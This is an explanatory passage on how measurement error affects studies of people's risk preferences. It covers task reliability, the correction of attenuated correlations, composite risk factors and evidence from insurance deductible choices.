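The behavioural tasks, which are the closest to the experiments economists use to measure utility, were the least reliable. On a typical task, error accounted for about three-quarters of the differences between people. Reliability was slightly higher for investment tasks (0.33) and slightly lower for insurance tasks (0.21). It reached 0.91 for questions about smoking, but smoking is addictive, so its stability may have little to do with a taste for risk. The self-reports were somewhat less stable over time than major personality traits.

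A task's reliability measures how well it tells people apart, so it can be low because people have similar attitudes, even if each person answers consistently. It equals the variance of true attitudes divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If true attitudes and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In a group whose true attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors give a reliability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, although people in this group answer just as consistently.

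### Links that measurement error hides

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. These correlations are below 0.5, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives as the usual standard for deciding that measures capture the same thing. But noisy measures can't reach that standard even if they do capture the same thing.

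If the errors in two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose people's attitudes in two tasks have a true correlation of 0.8, and each task has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be only 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, because half the variance in each task's scores is noise. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the tasks have little in common. If each task had a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect true correlation would produce an observed correlation of only 0.25.

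*Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops ways to correct for this in experiments, mainly by measuring the same attitude twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, any correlation between the answers must come from the attitude, so the researcher can estimate how much of each answer is noise and remove its effect. In the example, each task would correlate 0.5 with its own repetition, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 would recover the true 0.8. When Gillen and colleagues replicated three classic experiments with Caltech students, the results changed substantially once they allowed for error.

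Averages from the 2025 meta-analysis give a rough idea of how much disagreement correcting for measurement error can remove. For two behavioural tasks, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, so error could account for about three-quarters of the gap between the observed correlation and perfect agreement. For a behavioural task and a question about willingness to take risks, it raises 0.1 to 0.1 / √(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.26, so most of the disagreement remains. The corrected correlation is 0.67 for two propensity questions and 0.35 for two frequency measures.

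The corrected correlation of 0.8 is uncertain. Plausible reliabilities for behavioural tasks range from 0.17 to 0.34, which would put the corrected figure anywhere from 0.6 to above 1, an impossible value for a correlation. People who take two tasks on the same day may also be in the same passing mood for both, or misunderstand them in the same way, which would inflate the correlation. The correction also cannot remove an error that someone makes every time.

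Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that poor reliability is the main reason the measures disagree. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures shared a type and an area of life, such as health or investment, explained about 19%. But most of their measures were self-reports, so this result applies more to questionnaires than to lottery tasks.

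Another way to reduce error is to combine many measures. In 2017, Frey and colleagues assessed people on 39 measures of risk taking. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.20 within each type of measure and between 0.03 and 0.13 across types. The researchers nevertheless used a statistical model to identify a general tendency to take risks that was common to the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained. For the 109 people who retook the tests after six months, the first and second scores on the factor correlated at 0.85.

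Combining many such weakly correlated measures can still produce a stable score, because their errors tend to cancel out. If 39 measures have an average correlation of 0.1, their total has a reliability of 39 × 0.1 / (1 + 38 × 0.1) = 0.81. This score ranks people by their general appetite for risk, but it isn't a utility function. The model also needed a separate factor for choices among money lotteries, so a person's general score leaves out part of what makes them accept one bet and refuse another.

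### Insurance and pensions

Experimental results don't always predict what people do elsewhere. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, describe the evidence linking risk aversion to behaviour outside the laboratory as somewhat mixed, and suggest measurement error as a possible reason. Insurance records come from outside the laboratory and show several decisions that the same household made with its own money.

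Many of these decisions concern deductibles, the part of a claim that the household pays. Suppose a household pays $40 a year to cut its home deductible from $500 to $250, and has a 5% chance of making a claim. The extra cover is worth 0.05 × $250 = $12.50 a year on average, so the household seems to dislike risk strongly. Suppose it also refuses to pay $20 a year for the same cut on its car policy, where the chance of a claim is 10% and the extra cover is worth $25 on average. If the household knows these chances and follows expected utility, no utility function that rises with money can explain both decisions.

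Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used real deductible choices to test whether households have the same risk preferences when insuring their homes and their cars. They rejected that hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk-averse when insuring their homes. But the test assumes that households maximize expected utility and know their true chances of a claim. A household that overestimated its chance of a home claim would seem more risk-averse about its home even if it used the same utility function for both decisions.

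A later paper, *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016), assumes that a household's preferences are stable and allows for decision rules other than expected utility. Each deductible choice narrows the household's possible parameter values to a range. Suppose a household's home insurance fits any value of some parameter from 0.1 to 0.4, and its car insurance fits any value from 0.3 to 0.8. If its preferences are stable, the value must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. A researcher can therefore learn more from three lines of insurance than from one, but only if the assumption is true. When the ranges don't overlap, either the assumption or the model must be wrong.

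Even if no single utility function fits a person's choices, a researcher may still be able to use one decision to predict another. For example, every household might be more cautious about its home than its car, while the most cautious households are the same in both. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, tested whether people's rankings by caution were stable in this way. They compared the same employees' choices in five kinds of insurance, including health and disability cover, and in how they invested their 401(k) pension savings. They rejected the hypothesis that people's risk preferences in different areas are unrelated, and the relationship seemed substantial among the five kinds of insurance. These persistent differences between people support a general attitude to risk, but not the claim that each person has one utility function that fits all their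 choices.

How well one choice predicts another seems to depend on how similar the stakes are. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance, where far more money is at risk. The ranking of households by caution was stable across decisions with similar stakes, but not across decisions with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't appear to explain this pattern.

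Expected utility is particularly bad at connecting small stakes with large ones, because a utility function that curves enough to explain caution about small sums predicts absurd caution about large ones. Suppose the household that paid $40 for a lower home deductible has the utility function −exp(−rx), where x is its wealth. Economists often use this formula for people whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on how rich they are. To explain the $40 payment, r must be at least 0.0034. With that value, the household would turn down a coin toss between losing $250 and winning a million dollars. Matthew Rabin proved a more general version of this result in 2000.

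Experimenters can usually afford to offer only small bets, which makes it hard to use their results to advise people on major decisions. A utility function that fits a client's choices over $30 may do little to help a financial adviser predict how much of their pension the client would want to risk.
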